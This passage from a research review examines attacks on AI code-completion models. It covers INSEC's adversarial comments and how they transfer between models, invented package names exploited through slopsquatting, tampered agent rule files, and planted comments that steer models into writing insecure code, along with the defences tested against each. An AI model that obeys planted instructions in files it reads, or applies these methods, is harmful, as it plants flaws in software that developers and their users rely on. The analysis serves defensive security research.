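Later work also suggests that attackers often don't need a long search. *A Simple Adversarial Attack against Code Completion Engines* (Zhao and Geng, 2025) used the same threat model with a simpler way of producing comments, and raised GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct's rate from 18% to 68% across 12 weaknesses. (The paper calls this an absolute increase of 277.7%, but that is the relative increase. The absolute increase is 50 percentage points.) The 68% is less reliable than INSEC's figure because language models did much of the judging,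 and in one of the paper's examples GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct approved code in which GPT-4 found several problems. Munir and colleagues (2026) found that plain comments were enough on ten open models, but they didn't test closed ones.

Jenko and colleagues give a similar explanation for why such a weak attacker does so well. Code models have learned to follow comments, and they already tend to write many common flaws, so the attack only has to shift the model from one familiar option to another. The comment is also short enough that a capable model can ignore it when it's irrelevant.

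### The tasks and the judge

The dataset covers 16 weaknesses in five languages (Python, JavaScript, C/C++, Ruby and Go). Earlier poisoning studies had covered three or four weaknesses each. There are 192 tasks, 12 for each weakness. Jenko and colleagues took some from Pearce and colleagues' Copilot study, found others in GitHub projects and had GPT-4 write the rest, then revised them by hand. For each weakness, they used four tasks for the search, four to tune the method and four for the final test. The final rates come from 100 completions of each of the 64 test tasks.

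Jenko and colleagues used CodeQL to judge the final completions, but it was too slow to run during the search, so they used simple hand-written rules for that step. Using separate checks also reduced the risk of inflated final scores, because a search that optimised directly against CodeQL might have found comments that exploit the analyser's mistakes.

The 98% accuracy they report for CodeQL comes from a manual check of 50 cases, so the true figure could plausibly be as low as 89%. It measures precision, the share of reported flaws that were real, and gives little information about flaws that CodeQL missed. Missed flaws are a concern because, in a 2026 audit of security-hardened models by Tessa and colleagues, static analysers overestimated security by 7 to 21 times compared with a stricter check that also ran the code. For INSEC, missed flaws would make the rates too low both with and without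 the attack, so they are unlikely to explain the difference.

To measure correctness, Jenko and colleagues took solutions to the HumanEval problems, translated into all five languages, removed one line at a time, and asked each engine to fill the gap. The final test had about 600 of these tasks, and the researchers used unit tests to check whether each completed program worked.

### How much insecure code, and at what cost in quality

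Averaged over the 16 weaknesses, the vulnerability rate rose by around 50 percentage points in all the engines, and by up to 60. For GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, it rose from 22% to 73%. First-try correctness fell by less than 22% in relative terms, and hardly changed for GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and Copilot.

The attack's effect varied widely between weaknesses. On CodeLlama-7B, it pushed the rate of insecure code above 90% for more than a third of them, including several that the model had almost never produced before. It made no difference for cross-site scripting in JavaScript and improper input validation in Python, because the model's rate was already high. The effect on correctness also varied. CodeLlama-7B kept 89% of its first-try successes on average, but some comments eliminated a quarter or more of them while others eliminated almost none. The search scores candidates only by how much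 insecure code they produce, so it does not favor comments that preserve correctness.

The attack worked best at the low temperatures that coding assistants tend to use. An attacker can also target several weaknesses at once. On GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, both the vulnerability rate and correctness stayed high with four targets. With all 16, the engine still wrote almost twice as much insecure code as it did without the attack, though its ordinary code got worse. Targeting several weaknesses therefore makes it less important for the attacker to guess which one will come up in the victim's project.

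Jenko and colleagues conclude from the correctness results that future, more capable models may be even more exposed because they lose less quality under attack. Two of their side tests bear on this conclusion. One repeated the HumanEval test for C++ and JavaScript with human-written solutions. The other used 333 completions from RepoBench, a benchmark built from GitHub repositories, and measured how closely the predicted line matched the real one. All figures compare the attacked engine with the original.

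| Engine | First-try correctness, C++ and JavaScript | Exact matches, RepoBench | Character-level similarity, RepoBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-3B | 78.0% | 95.4% | 87.0% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 88.2% | 102.4% | 96.5% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 89.5% | 87.8% | 83.8% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 87.0% | 90.8% | 87.6% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 94.6% | 85.2% | 87.1% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct | not in this test | 87.8% | 96.2% |

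On the unit tests, the largest StarCoder2 model keeps the most of its performance, but the 7-billion-parameter version keeps slightly less than the 3-billion one. On RepoBench, the largest StarCoder2 model instead loses the most exact matches, and GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct loses 12% of them. RepoBench is the weaker measure of quality because a line can differ from the original and still be correct. Even so, the claim that more capable models lose less is supported by only a handful of models and one kind of test.

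### What an attacker gets without querying the target

Some services limit how many queries a customer can send, and a provider might notice someone running a search. Jenko and colleagues therefore also tested comments that they had developed on open models. On GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, comments from StarCoder-3B raised the vulnerability rate from 22% to 55%, and comments from CodeLlama-7B raised it to 59%. Comments developed on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct itself reached 73%. The share of the full effect that transfer recovers is

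(rate with transferred comment − rate with no attack) / (rate with directly developed comment − rate with no attack)

For StarCoder-3B this is (55 − 22) / (73 − 22), or about 65%, and for CodeLlama-7B it is 37/51, or about 73%. With so few tasks, the gap between the two open models could easily be due to chance. Both fall well short of a direct search, so querying the target helps, but an attacker who never queries it still gets about two-thirds of the effect.

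Jenko and colleagues treated the open models as black boxes too, so their experiment compares querying the target with querying a substitute and doesn't measure how much gradients would help. An attacker who used the substitute's weights might find better comments, or might only find comments that fit the substitute too closely.

Del Orbe, Hastings and Vaidyan (2026), in *Context-Based Adversarial Attacks on AI Code Generators*, report similar figures for two open models (CodeT5+ and CodeLlama) and two closed ones (GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4). They took prompts that had produced vulnerable code at least a quarter of the time on one model and sent them unchanged to the others. They define the transfer rate as

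transfer rate = success rate on the new model / success rate on the original model

From open to closed models, the ratio ranged from 0.65 to 0.82. It was 0.90 from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-4, and 0.58 to 0.68 from the closed models to the open ones. INSEC's comments reached 80% and 82% on the models they came from and 55% and 59% after transfer, so their ratios are 0.69 and 0.72. But the ratio includes insecure code that the second model would have written without an attack. GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct writes insecure code 22% of the time with no attack, so a comment from StarCoder-3B that had no effect on it would still score 22/80 = 0.28. This doesn't affect the result for Del Orbe and colleagues' closed models, which wrote no vulnerable code in the neutral condition. Their prompts were ordinary English, though, so it's not surprising that a second model that reads English responds to them too.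 The transfer of INSEC's comments is more interesting because most of them are hard for a person to interpret.

One explanation is that different code models are sensitive to the same tokens. *Attribution-guided Adversarial Code Prompt Generation for Code Completion Models* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2024) used gradients to find which tokens in a program most affect a model's completion, then changed the code at those points without altering what it does. The important tokens were almost identical across 13 models from seven families. If that also holds for closed models, someone could use an open model to find which tokens most affect a closed one.

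### From a small white-box model to large closed ones

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) provide a clearer test of white-box access in *Transfer Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks* (also presented at the software engineering conference ASE in 2024). They took adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes meant to cause a mistake, from an attack on a model with only 48 million parameters. The attack had used that model's gradients to choose up to five places to change in a program without altering what the program does, for example by renaming a variable or adding a line that has no effect.

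The task was to name a function from its code, choosing from a list of 500 names. Zhang and colleagues started with 1,000 functions that the small model had named correctly. For each large model, they kept only the functions it also named correctly, and measured how many it got wrong after the changes. They then tried two defences that alter only the prompt. One added examples of changed code, and the other added instructions, written by GPT-4, telling the model to undo the changes before naming the function.

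| Model | Wrong after the changes | With examples in the prompt | With GPT-4's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The small model | 44.8% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 29.5% | 30.2% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4 | 21.0% | 14.6% | 3.9% |
| Claude Instant 1 | 25.1% | 9.7% | not tested |
| Claude 2 | 23.0% | 10.9% | not tested |

CodeLlama had the highest error rate, at 53%, but it named only 9% of the original functions correctly, so the 53% comes from 90 examples.

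Changes computed on a tiny model mislead much larger ones between a fifth and a third of the time. Comparing changed programs with unchanged ones makes it hard to tell how much of this is due to the gradients, because misleading variable names and useless lines might confuse a model wherever someone puts them. A set of random changes of the same size would be the natural control. The task was also naming functions, which is different from writing them, and a wrong name is not a security flaw.

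The defences are more encouraging than any that worked against INSEC, at least for GPT-4, where the error rate fell from 21.0% to 3.9%. However, they also caused GPT-4 to misname about 5% of the unchanged functions it had previously named correctly. The most effective instructions described the kinds of change the attacker had made, which a defender won't always know.

### What the attacker must already control

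The strongest reason to doubt INSEC's practical importance is that f has to sit between the victim and the service. The 2024 version left how an attacker would get there out of scope, but mentioned possibilities such as a malicious plug-in or service, or intercepting requests. For the 2025 version, Jenko and colleagues built a demonstration plug-in that alters Copilot's requests, which shows that the position is technically attainable. For ethical reasons, they didn't try the whole attack on real users. The 73% is therefore the rate once an attacker is in place, and there is no estimate of how often an attacker would get that far.

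Someone who controls a plug-in also has simpler options. Jenko and colleagues note that a malicious editor plug-in can run any command with the user's privileges, enough to steal passwords or change the source files directly. INSEC adds more for an attacker who handles only the traffic to the model, such as a company that resells access to it. Unlike theft, INSEC also leaves a flaw in the finished product that affects the product's own users.

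An attacker who handles the traffic could instead send requests to their own malicious model, or edit the completions on the way back. The authors argue that running a model that matches a commercial service's quality and speed would take a lot of money. That was a good answer in 2024, but it gets weaker as open models improve. Against editing completions, they argue in the 2024 version that inserting flaws into finished code is difficult and costly, and would make the assistant slower and less useful. This is convincing for a memory error that depends on several lines, but less so for a flaw that depends on one value, such as the choice of a hash function. Several of the 16 weaknesses are of that kind.

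### Old models and few tasks

The two commercial engines in the study are out of date. The Copilot tests used the June 2024 version. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists September 28, 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, so the commercial model behind most of the detailed results should no longer be available. Zhao and Geng's follow-up used the same model, so it has the same limitation.

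No replication of INSEC on a 2026 model appears to have been published. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest test in *Usability as a Weapon*. They attacked newer closed models, including GPT-5.2-chat and Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, by changing only the request. Their attacker is an outsider who files a feature request that a developer passes on to the model. They started from 75 tasks covering 25 weaknesses, and attacked a model only on tasks it had first solved correctly and securely. An attack counted as successful if the new program still worked but failed a security check that the old one had passed. Asking for extra features succeeded about 82% to 86% of the time, and asking for qualities such as simpler or faster code succeeded 56% to 61% of the time. Requirements that put convenience ahead of security succeeded 94% to 98% of the time, but making such a requirement is close to asking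 for the flaw.

This is good evidence that input alone can still lead newer closed models to write insecure code, but it doesn't show that INSEC would work on them. Each of the new requirements was written for a single task, and the developer can read them. INSEC needs one comment that works on requests nobody has seen in advance, which is harder to find. How hard it would be to find one for current models is unknown.

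The number of tasks is a smaller worry. The 100 completions of a task tend to resemble one another, so they carry less information than 100 independent results. But even if all 100 always had the same outcome, leaving in effect only 64 results per engine, the margin of error on a rate of 73% would be about 11 points, far too small to explain a rise of 51. The rates for single weaknesses are much less certain because each depends on four tasks. The tasks are also short, averaging 9 to 34 lines. On RepoBench, ordinary completions hold up fairly well in a larger project, but Jenko and colleagues measured insecure code only on the short tasks. A comment of a few words might matter less among thousands of lines of context.

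### The defences

Jenko and colleagues propose three measures to the companies that run completion services. A service could warn the user when the same text turns up unusually often in their requests, clean up prompts before the model receives them, or interrupt a customer whose repeated queries look like a search. They also tested several defences that a provider could add to the prompt or the input filter:

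| Defence | Effect on the attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A comment asking for secure code | Vulnerability rate fell from 76% to 62%, still far above the 22% without an attack | Not reported |
| Removing all comments | Would remove the attack's comment too | First-try correctness fell to 89.6% of normal |
| Allowing only basic (ASCII) characters | None after a new search: 73.1%, against 72.5% without the restriction | Not reported |
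| Rejecting improbable text, strict threshold | Caught over 89% of attacked requests | First-try correctness on ordinary requests fell below 30% of normal |
| Rejecting improbable text, lenient threshold | Caught none | No loss of correctness |

The comment asking for secure code reduced the attack's effect by about a quarter when the attacker didn't know about it. An attacker who knew about the comment could rerun the search with it in place.

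Removing comments is the only defense in the table that reliably stops the attack, but Jenko and colleagues reject it because it reduces correctness about as much as INSEC does on weaker models. They're probably right that programmers wouldn't accept this for everyday use, since many write comments to tell the assistant what they want. A company might accept it for a few sensitive files. They report only two thresholds for the filter that rejects improbable text. One is strict enough to ruin the service and the other catches nothing, so a setting in between might do a little better than either.

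They don't expect static analysis to solve the problem in practice, because many teams configure the tools badly or don't use them, and an attacker could target flaws that the tools miss.

The transfer result weakens the case for interrupting repeated queries, because an attacker who is shut out of the target can search on an open model and still get about two-thirds of the effect. Watching for repeated text seems more promising. INSEC relies on a fixed comment to stay fast and cheap, and that comment appears in every request from the same victim. Licence notices and import lines repeat too, so a provider would need to distinguish them from the attack, perhaps by checking whether the text is in the user's open file. Jenko and colleagues didn't test this idea, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

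### Disclosure

Jenko and colleagues informed the developers of the affected models 45 days before making any version of the work public. They withheld the comments their search found and printed stand-ins as examples, but they released the dataset and code so that other researchers could repeat and extend the work.

Withholding the comments keeps people from copying them, but it won't stop anyone who can run the released code and spend a few dollars. The authors argue that exposing such weaknesses in good faith eventually makes widely used systems safer, though that depends on whether providers act on the findings.

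### Query-only and white-box attacks compared

The closest white-box counterparts to INSEC are SVEN's learned prefix for insecure code and the altered weights that Schuster and colleagues tested in 2020. The table compares them with INSEC's direct search and with the version of INSEC that uses an open model as a substitute.

| | Query-only search on the target | Search on an open model, then transfer | White-box attack (prefix or altered weights) |
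|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Queries to the target, and control of the victim's requests | An open model, and control of the victim's requests | The model's weights, and control of the copy that the victim uses or of the hidden states it receives |
| Cost of preparation | At most $5.80 per weakness on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct | About $6 to $12 of GPU time per weakness | Under three hours of training for a prefix, or further training of the whole model; then the cost of distributing or hosting it |
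| Persistence | Until someone removes whatever alters the requests | The same | As long as the prefix stays attached or people use the altered copy |
| Reach | Only users whose requests the attacker can alter, but including customers of closed services | The same | Everyone who uses the altered copy, but not customers of a closed service unless the attacker gets inside it |
| Visibility to the provider | Many similar queries during the search, then the same text in every request | No sign of the search, then the same text in every request | None for the original developer if the altered copy runs elsewhere |

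The model behind a closed service, unlike a downloaded copy, can also change at any time, and an update might weaken a comment that an attacker developed on the old version. But INSEC's comments kept about two-thirds of their effect when transferred between models from different companies, so a provider shouldn't count on a routine update to remove the problem.

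## 2024 to 2026: Package names that models invent

Models invent package names on their own, so an attacker can exploit those names without tampering with the model or a programmer's requests. Jenko and colleagues' attack, by contrast, requires altering the requests before they reach the model.

Most programs depend on packages, which are bundles of code that other people have published. Python programmers usually install them from a public registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers from one called npm. A package hallucination is a model's reference to a package that does not exist. Trying to install it normally produces an error, but if someone has since registered the name, the same command installs whatever that person uploaded. Slopsquatting means registering a malicious package under a name that models invent. Nesbitt (2025), in *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion*, recalls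 that Seth Larson suggested the word in April 2025, in a conversation about what registries could learn from failed installations.

### What the attacker needs

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, assume an attacker who can query the same models as the victims but can't change them. The attacker asks ordinary programming questions, notes which packages in the answers don't exist, and registers malicious packages under those names. This attack takes less skill than INSEC, since the attacker doesn't have to search for an input that misleads the model. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, puts the cost of some 200,000 answers from five models at only about $1,160. Anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads.

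The attack then depends on a victim asking a similar question, getting the same invented name and installing the package without checking it, none of which the attacker controls. A coding agent that installs packages on its own can skip that check. Attackers also don't have to wait for a model to make a mistake. In *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that tampered rule files, which tell coding agents how to work, can make agents replace legitimate packages with ones the attacker controls.

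The attack is practical only if models repeat the same invented names. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name appeared in all ten runs, and in 39% it never appeared again. Lower temperatures reduced the overall rate of invented names but didn't eliminate them, because an invented name can be the model's most probable answer.

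### The 2024 baseline

Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models, in Python and JavaScript. Half of the prompts were questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow. A language model wrote the other half from the descriptions of popular packages. The researchers compared every package name with lists taken from the registries in January 2024 and calculated

hallucination rate = invented package mentions / all package mentions

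The models invented the package name in 19.7% of 2.23 million mentions, producing 205,474 different invented names. The average rate was 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%.

The researchers got most of these names by asking each model which packages its code needed and which would help with the task, rather than from the code itself. They asked because only 7% of the output contained an installation command, and import statements name modules, which can differ from the packages that contain them. A programmer facing an error might well ask the same questions, but someone who only runs the code would see fewer of these names.

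Most of the names were not misspellings of real ones. Only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two character edits of an existing package, and nearly half were at least six edits away. Another 8.7% were real JavaScript packages that the model had suggested for Python.

### The 2026 replication

Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. The figures below come from the November 2026 version of the paper, which replaces all earlier numbers.

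| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Python only | JavaScript only | Answers with an invented name | Refused or no usable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
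| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini ranks worst by one measure and best by the other, mainly because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. Of its answers that did contain usable code, about 3.1% include an invented package name, which puts it in the middle of the ranking.

Churilov concludes that the 2026 models match the best commercial models of 2024, and that the gap between open and closed models has disappeared. The first conclusion is based on rates that aren't strictly comparable, because Churilov took names from installation commands and import statements in the answers, whereas Spracklen and colleagues got most of theirs by asking follow-up questions. The second is based on only one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, and smaller open models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated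 Code* (2026) reports an average Python rate of 24.7% for eight models, at least two of which have fewer than 2 billion parameters.

The prompts may also have entered the newer models' training data, since Spracklen and colleagues had published them, and this could make the 2026 rates too low.

### Why the corrected rates are lower

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave rates of 4.62% to 6.10%. They counted any name missing from an old list of packages as invented, which wrongly included packages that appeared after the list was made.

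The November version checks names against the live registries, using two separate lookup methods for each. A name counts as absent only if both methods fail to find it in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. If the package exists, Churilov compares its creation date with the time of the model's answer. The name counts as a correct reference if the package already existed then, and as a hallucination that was later registered if someone created the package afterwards.

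Every model's rate fell by about a fifth, but the live lookups explain only part of the drop. The corrections removed 1,592 mentions across the five models, of which 299 (19%) referred to packages that already existed. Another 305 were names that the registries forbid, such as names containing spaces. The largest group, 906 mentions, came from correct import statements. For example, Python programs that use the package PyYAML contain the line `import yaml`, so a checker that looks for a package called "yaml" may wrongly report a hallucination. Churilov now excludes such names unless a model also tried to install them, because an installation command fetches whatever package has that exact name.

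### The names that all five models invent

Of the 2,282 different invented names in the study, 104 (under 5%) appeared in the output of all five models, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. These names account for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of invented names, or 42%. An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of four companies' models.

Churilov suggests two reasons why different models invent the same package names. Tutorials often refer to a package by an informal name, and several companies train on the same tutorials. Models may also extend a naming convention to packages that don't follow it. More than half of the shared names are one character edit away from a real package's name, which fits either explanation.

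Attackers can't register at least four of the 104 names, because these belong to an npm scope, a name prefix that only its owner can publish under. PyPI's security team and the security company Socket reviewed Churilov's earlier list and found that outsiders could register 41 of its Python names and 12 of its JavaScript names. That list included some names later found to be false alarms, so it is unknown how many of the current 104 outsiders could register.

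### Does publishing the names attract attackers?

Churilov reported the list of shared names privately in April 2026, then accidentally made it public a day later. The list remained public until November 7. This created a natural experiment, because the study's other invented names had never been published. Churilov wrote the analysis plan before checking which names had been registered.

After about six months, someone had registered 1 of the 104 published names (1.0%) and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones (1.1%). The main test compared the published names with similar names that exactly four models had invented. It found 0 registrations among 87 published names and 2 among 101 unpublished ones. Its 95% confidence interval rules out a registration rate more than 2.5 percentage points higher for published names. Comparing the published names with all the unpublished ones gives a looser limit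 of 4.2 points.

Few people may have noticed the list, though. The archive containing it was downloaded 20 times, and one person made a public copy of the repository. The experiment is decent evidence that a little-noticed leak didn't cause a rush of registrations, but weak evidence about the effect of a list that attackers know of. Attackers can also generate such names themselves, which may be why publication made no visible difference.

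Of the 25 registered names, one is known to have carried malware, and npm removed it. Two were empty packages, one of which was openly a reservation. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of the other 22, so the 1% is the share of names registered for any purpose.

At least 23 other names that the models suggested had hosted malware before the study began. Thirteen of these are on npm, which replaced the malicious packages with harmless placeholders that keep others from taking the names. The ten malicious packages on PyPI are gone. These cases show that models recommend names that attackers have used, but not that the attackers chose them because of models. Some attackers may have been relying on human typing errors.

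### How large is the threat?

Other evidence shows that people and agents try to install invented packages. The security researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under a name that models kept inventing, and it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months, according to *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*. The security company Aikido says that Alibaba had copied the faulty installation command into a public repository's instructions, so some of the downloads may have come from people who never asked a model. Download counts also include repeated installations by the same automated systems.

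In January 2026, Aikido's Charlie Eriksen registered an npm package name that a model had invented, before an attacker could. The name came from a single set of unreviewed, AI-written instructions for agents. Xygeni's *Slopsquatting Evolution* (2026) reports that the instructions had spread to 237 repositories and that agents were still trying to install the package every day. Once an invented name gets into files that people copy, the risk no longer depends on how often models invent it again.

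Attackers may be trying the method on a larger scale. Loupia (2026), in *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*, describes nearly 800 malicious packages that appeared on npm within 48 hours in August 2026. Their names resemble those that models invent, but the resemblance doesn't prove that a model suggested them.

The risk from an ordinary request appears to be small. In Churilov's study, 2% to 3% of answers contained an invented name, and about 1% of those names were registered within six months. If registered names come up about as often as the others, roughly 3 answers in 10,000 would point to a package registered in that period, and most of those registrations aren't known to be malicious. Attackers can raise their chances by registering the names that models invent most often. Across a very large number of requests, even a small share could produce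 many installations.

How often models invent packages also depends on the request. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, found almost no invented packages when recent models worked on realistic benchmark tasks, and call slopsquatting a "tail-risk problem". Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested the small model Llama 3.1 8B on 300 prompts. For routine tasks, its answers still contained suspicious packages after a retry at most 10% of the time. For prompts designed to bait it into inventing names, they did up to 73% of the time. The danger is therefore greatest when someone asks for an obscure tool, which is also when they are least likely to recognise a wrong name.

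### Checking before installation

The simplest defence is to look up every suggested package in the registry and block those that don't exist. This stops accidental errors but fails once a slopsquatting attacker has registered the name, so Spracklen and colleagues consider such filters ineffective.

A model can also recommend a package that exists but is wrong for the task. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names that a research paper had given as examples of hallucinations, and all four existed on PyPI. One is a text formatter, last updated in 2012, that a model may recommend to someone who wants to extract tables from PDF files.

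Raj and Sahu add a second check that looks at a package's name, its number of maintainers and whether it links to a GitHub page. Their system flagged 179 package mentions as hallucinations, and 90 of those mentions were of packages that existed. They conclude that an existence check alone would have caught only the other half. The flags mark suspicious descriptions rather than confirmed malware, so they don't establish how many of the existing packages attackers controlled. One name also accounts for 36 of the 90 flags.

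Hillah and colleagues use a package's age, number of releases, author and summary to estimate the probability that it is a hallucination or a trap. Across 1,734 code samples, this produced ten warnings that an existence check would not have raised. All ten were about the same two packages. The system gave each a probability of only about 30%, and both may be legitimate new projects. Programmers can use such a score to decide which packages to examine, but it would be a poor basis for blocking packages automatically.

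A company can instead allow only packages that someone has reviewed. This is slower, and the list needs constant updating, but an attacker can't get a package onto the list just by registering its name.

### What registries can do

Registries can protect everyone from an invented package name by blocking its registration. PyPI already has a list of prohibited names and treats some different spellings as the same name. npm has scopes and security placeholders. The 104 shared names make up 42% of the invented mentions in Churilov's data, so reserving those still available could remove a good part of the risk with little work. This wouldn't cover the thousands of rarer names, and registries would need to update the list as models change.

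Package registries could use their own logs to choose which names to reserve. Each failed installation leaves an entry with the requested name, and names that fail often are worth reserving. Nesbitt points out that an attacker could use the same logs to choose which names to register.

### Training the names away

The model's developer can also try to make the model invent fewer package names. Spracklen and colleagues fine-tuned a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 560,000 responses from their initial experiments, after filtering out the invented packages. The hallucination rate fell from 16.1% to 2.7%, but pass@1 on HumanEval also fell, from 51.4% to 25.3%. Retrieving descriptions of relevant real packages and adding them to the prompt required no change to the weights, but lowered the hallucination rate only to 12.2%. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses*, the same kind of retrieval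 worked better, cutting the average Python rate from 24.7% to 11.5%, while three methods that change how the model chooses tokens raised the rate.

Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, tried to avoid the loss of coding ability with a method called adaptive unlearning. The model answers a prompt, and a program looks up each package it names in a copy of the PyPI registry. As in SVEN, training then treats different tokens differently:

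L = L_valid + 1.25 × L_invented + L_other

The first term makes the names of existing packages more probable, the second makes invented names less probable, and the third keeps the surrounding text close to what the model would have written before training. When a prompt stops producing invented names, the model rewords it and training continues on the new version. Without this rewording, the rate stayed above 10%.

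On a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the full method lowered the hallucination rate from 21.2% to 2.6%, and the average coding score rose from 67.0% to 68.6%. On a 16-billion-parameter model, the hallucination rate fell from 27.8% to 6.1%, but the coding score also fell, from 77.4% to 73.2%.

The researchers trained on 20 prompts chosen because they produced invented names and tested on 40 rewordings of the same prompts, so the results don't show how well the method works on new tasks. The change to the smaller model was also less "surgical" than the paper's title suggests. The changed model's KL divergence from the original was only 0.08 on ordinary code, but 0.99 on general instructions, not far below the 1.42 on package questions.

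The method also uses the registry to decide which names are valid. If an attacker registers an invented name before training, the program labels it as valid, and training makes the model more likely to recommend the malicious package. *LLM Ghostbusters* calls this "oracle poisoning" and recommends using a copy of the registry audited for such packages. Churilov's 1% registration rate suggests that few names would be affected, but the attacker can choose which ones, and nothing in the training process would reveal the mistake. The hallucination rate is an unreliable measure of safety for the same reason. Once an attacker registers an invented name, later answers that contain it no longer count as hallucinations, so the rate can fall even though the danger has increased.

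## 2025 to 2026: Untrusted comments and files that change the code written

An attacker using INSEC has to get between the programmer's editor and the model. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 assume an attacker with less control, who can't change the model or the request and can only write some of the text that an assistant later reads, such as a file in a shared repository.

The attacker can plant an instruction in a file the model reads, usually as a comment telling it to write something insecurely. Planted instructions can also make coding agents run commands, which is a separate danger. The attacker can instead change ordinary code, for example by renaming a variable, so that the program behaves the same but the model writes something different next. Defences against planted instructions may not stop this second attack, because a renamed variable contains no instruction for the model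 to ignore.

### Comments that models follow

Munir and colleagues describe the planted comment as a "confused deputy" problem, in which a program uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none. A programmer who hasn't read every line of a file asks the assistant to finish it, and the assistant follows an outsider's instruction in the comment as part of the job.

The researchers tested ten open-weight models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Four were base models, trained only to continue text, and six were instruction-tuned, or trained further to follow requests. For the attack, they wrote 700 unfinished Python functions that handle web requests, each with a comment stating an insecure objective. For comparison, they used 700 ordinary Python tasks. Each model completed every task once, and the researchers counted a program as vulnerable if any of five detectors reported a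 weakness of at least medium severity.

With the planted comments, 77.4% to 92.3% of completions were vulnerable, depending on the model, compared with 1.7% to 5.1% on the ordinary tasks. Most of the vulnerable programs had a flaw rated high or critical.

Instruction tuning made little difference. The base models averaged 86.5% and the instruction-tuned ones 84.5%. In the three pairs of models that differed only in this tuning, the rate fell from 87.7% to 85.0%, from 88.4% to 84.7% and from 92.3% to 84.1%. So models don't learn to follow such comments from instruction tuning. They probably learn it from ordinary code, where a comment usually describes what the next few lines do. Size also made little difference, since the 13-billion-parameter model scored about the same as one with 7 billion.

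### How much of the effect comes from the comment?

The gap between 5% and 77% overstates the comment's effect because the two sets of tasks are different. In every attack task, text from a visitor reaches a sensitive operation, while most ordinary tasks offer little opportunity for a security flaw. He and Vechev's unmodified model wrote insecure code about 41% of the time on security-critical tasks with no attacker involved, so the right baseline for these web functions could be far above 5%. The natural test is to run the same functions with and without the insecure comment. Munir and colleagues acknowledge this, but they had no matching secure versions of the tasks.

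In the prompt, the user asks the model to complete the parts marked by the comment, so a model that does this is following the user's request as well as the attacker's comment. The experiment therefore measures how readily models write insecure code when the prompt directs them to an insecure instruction. It is weaker evidence of whether they would act on a stray comment in an imported file that the user never mentioned.

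The choice of detectors matters less. One of the five detectors matches patterns that may overlap with the flaws requested in the comments. Without that detector, the attack rate was still 62% to 79% for eight of the models and 46% to 54% for the other two.

The study also starts with the comment already in the model's input, so it doesn't measure how often an outsider's comment would get that far, or how often a programmer would accept the resulting code. It includes no closed models and none with extensive safety training. The paper does give one example from a much newer model, though a single example is only suggestive. DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused a direct request for an insecure feature but wrote it when the same objective appeared as a comment.

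Del Orbe and colleagues partly fill the gap by testing two older closed models. When a comment explicitly asked for an insecure method, the share of vulnerable programs rose from zero to 100% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and to 80% for GPT-4. Comments that only hinted at insecurity worked 40% of the time on GPT-3.5-Turbo and 10% on GPT-4. These figures are approximate because the paper's tables don't quite agree. For example, the success rates of the three kinds of attack on GPT-4 average 33%, but the summary table gives 40%.

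Newer models may be harder to fool. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) cites evidence that leading models now resist adversarial comments in code. But that paper is about detecting vulnerabilities, and reviewing code does not require a model to follow instructions in the comments. It is still unknown how often the best models of late 2026 would follow a planted comment while writing code.

The comment's position may matter too. Munir and colleagues moved it to the top, middle and bottom of the file in 30 tasks for each of two models, and the rate stayed between 70% and 87%. But Del Orbe and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 62% of the time when the planted text came just before the code to be written, and 23% of the time when it was at least 300 tokens away. Both results may well hold, because the web functions were short and even a comment at the top was close to where the model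 had to write code. In a large project, a planted comment might often be too far away to have much effect.

### Renaming a variable

Renaming a variable everywhere it is used does not change how a program runs. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) points out that doing so can still change what a human or a model expects the code to do.

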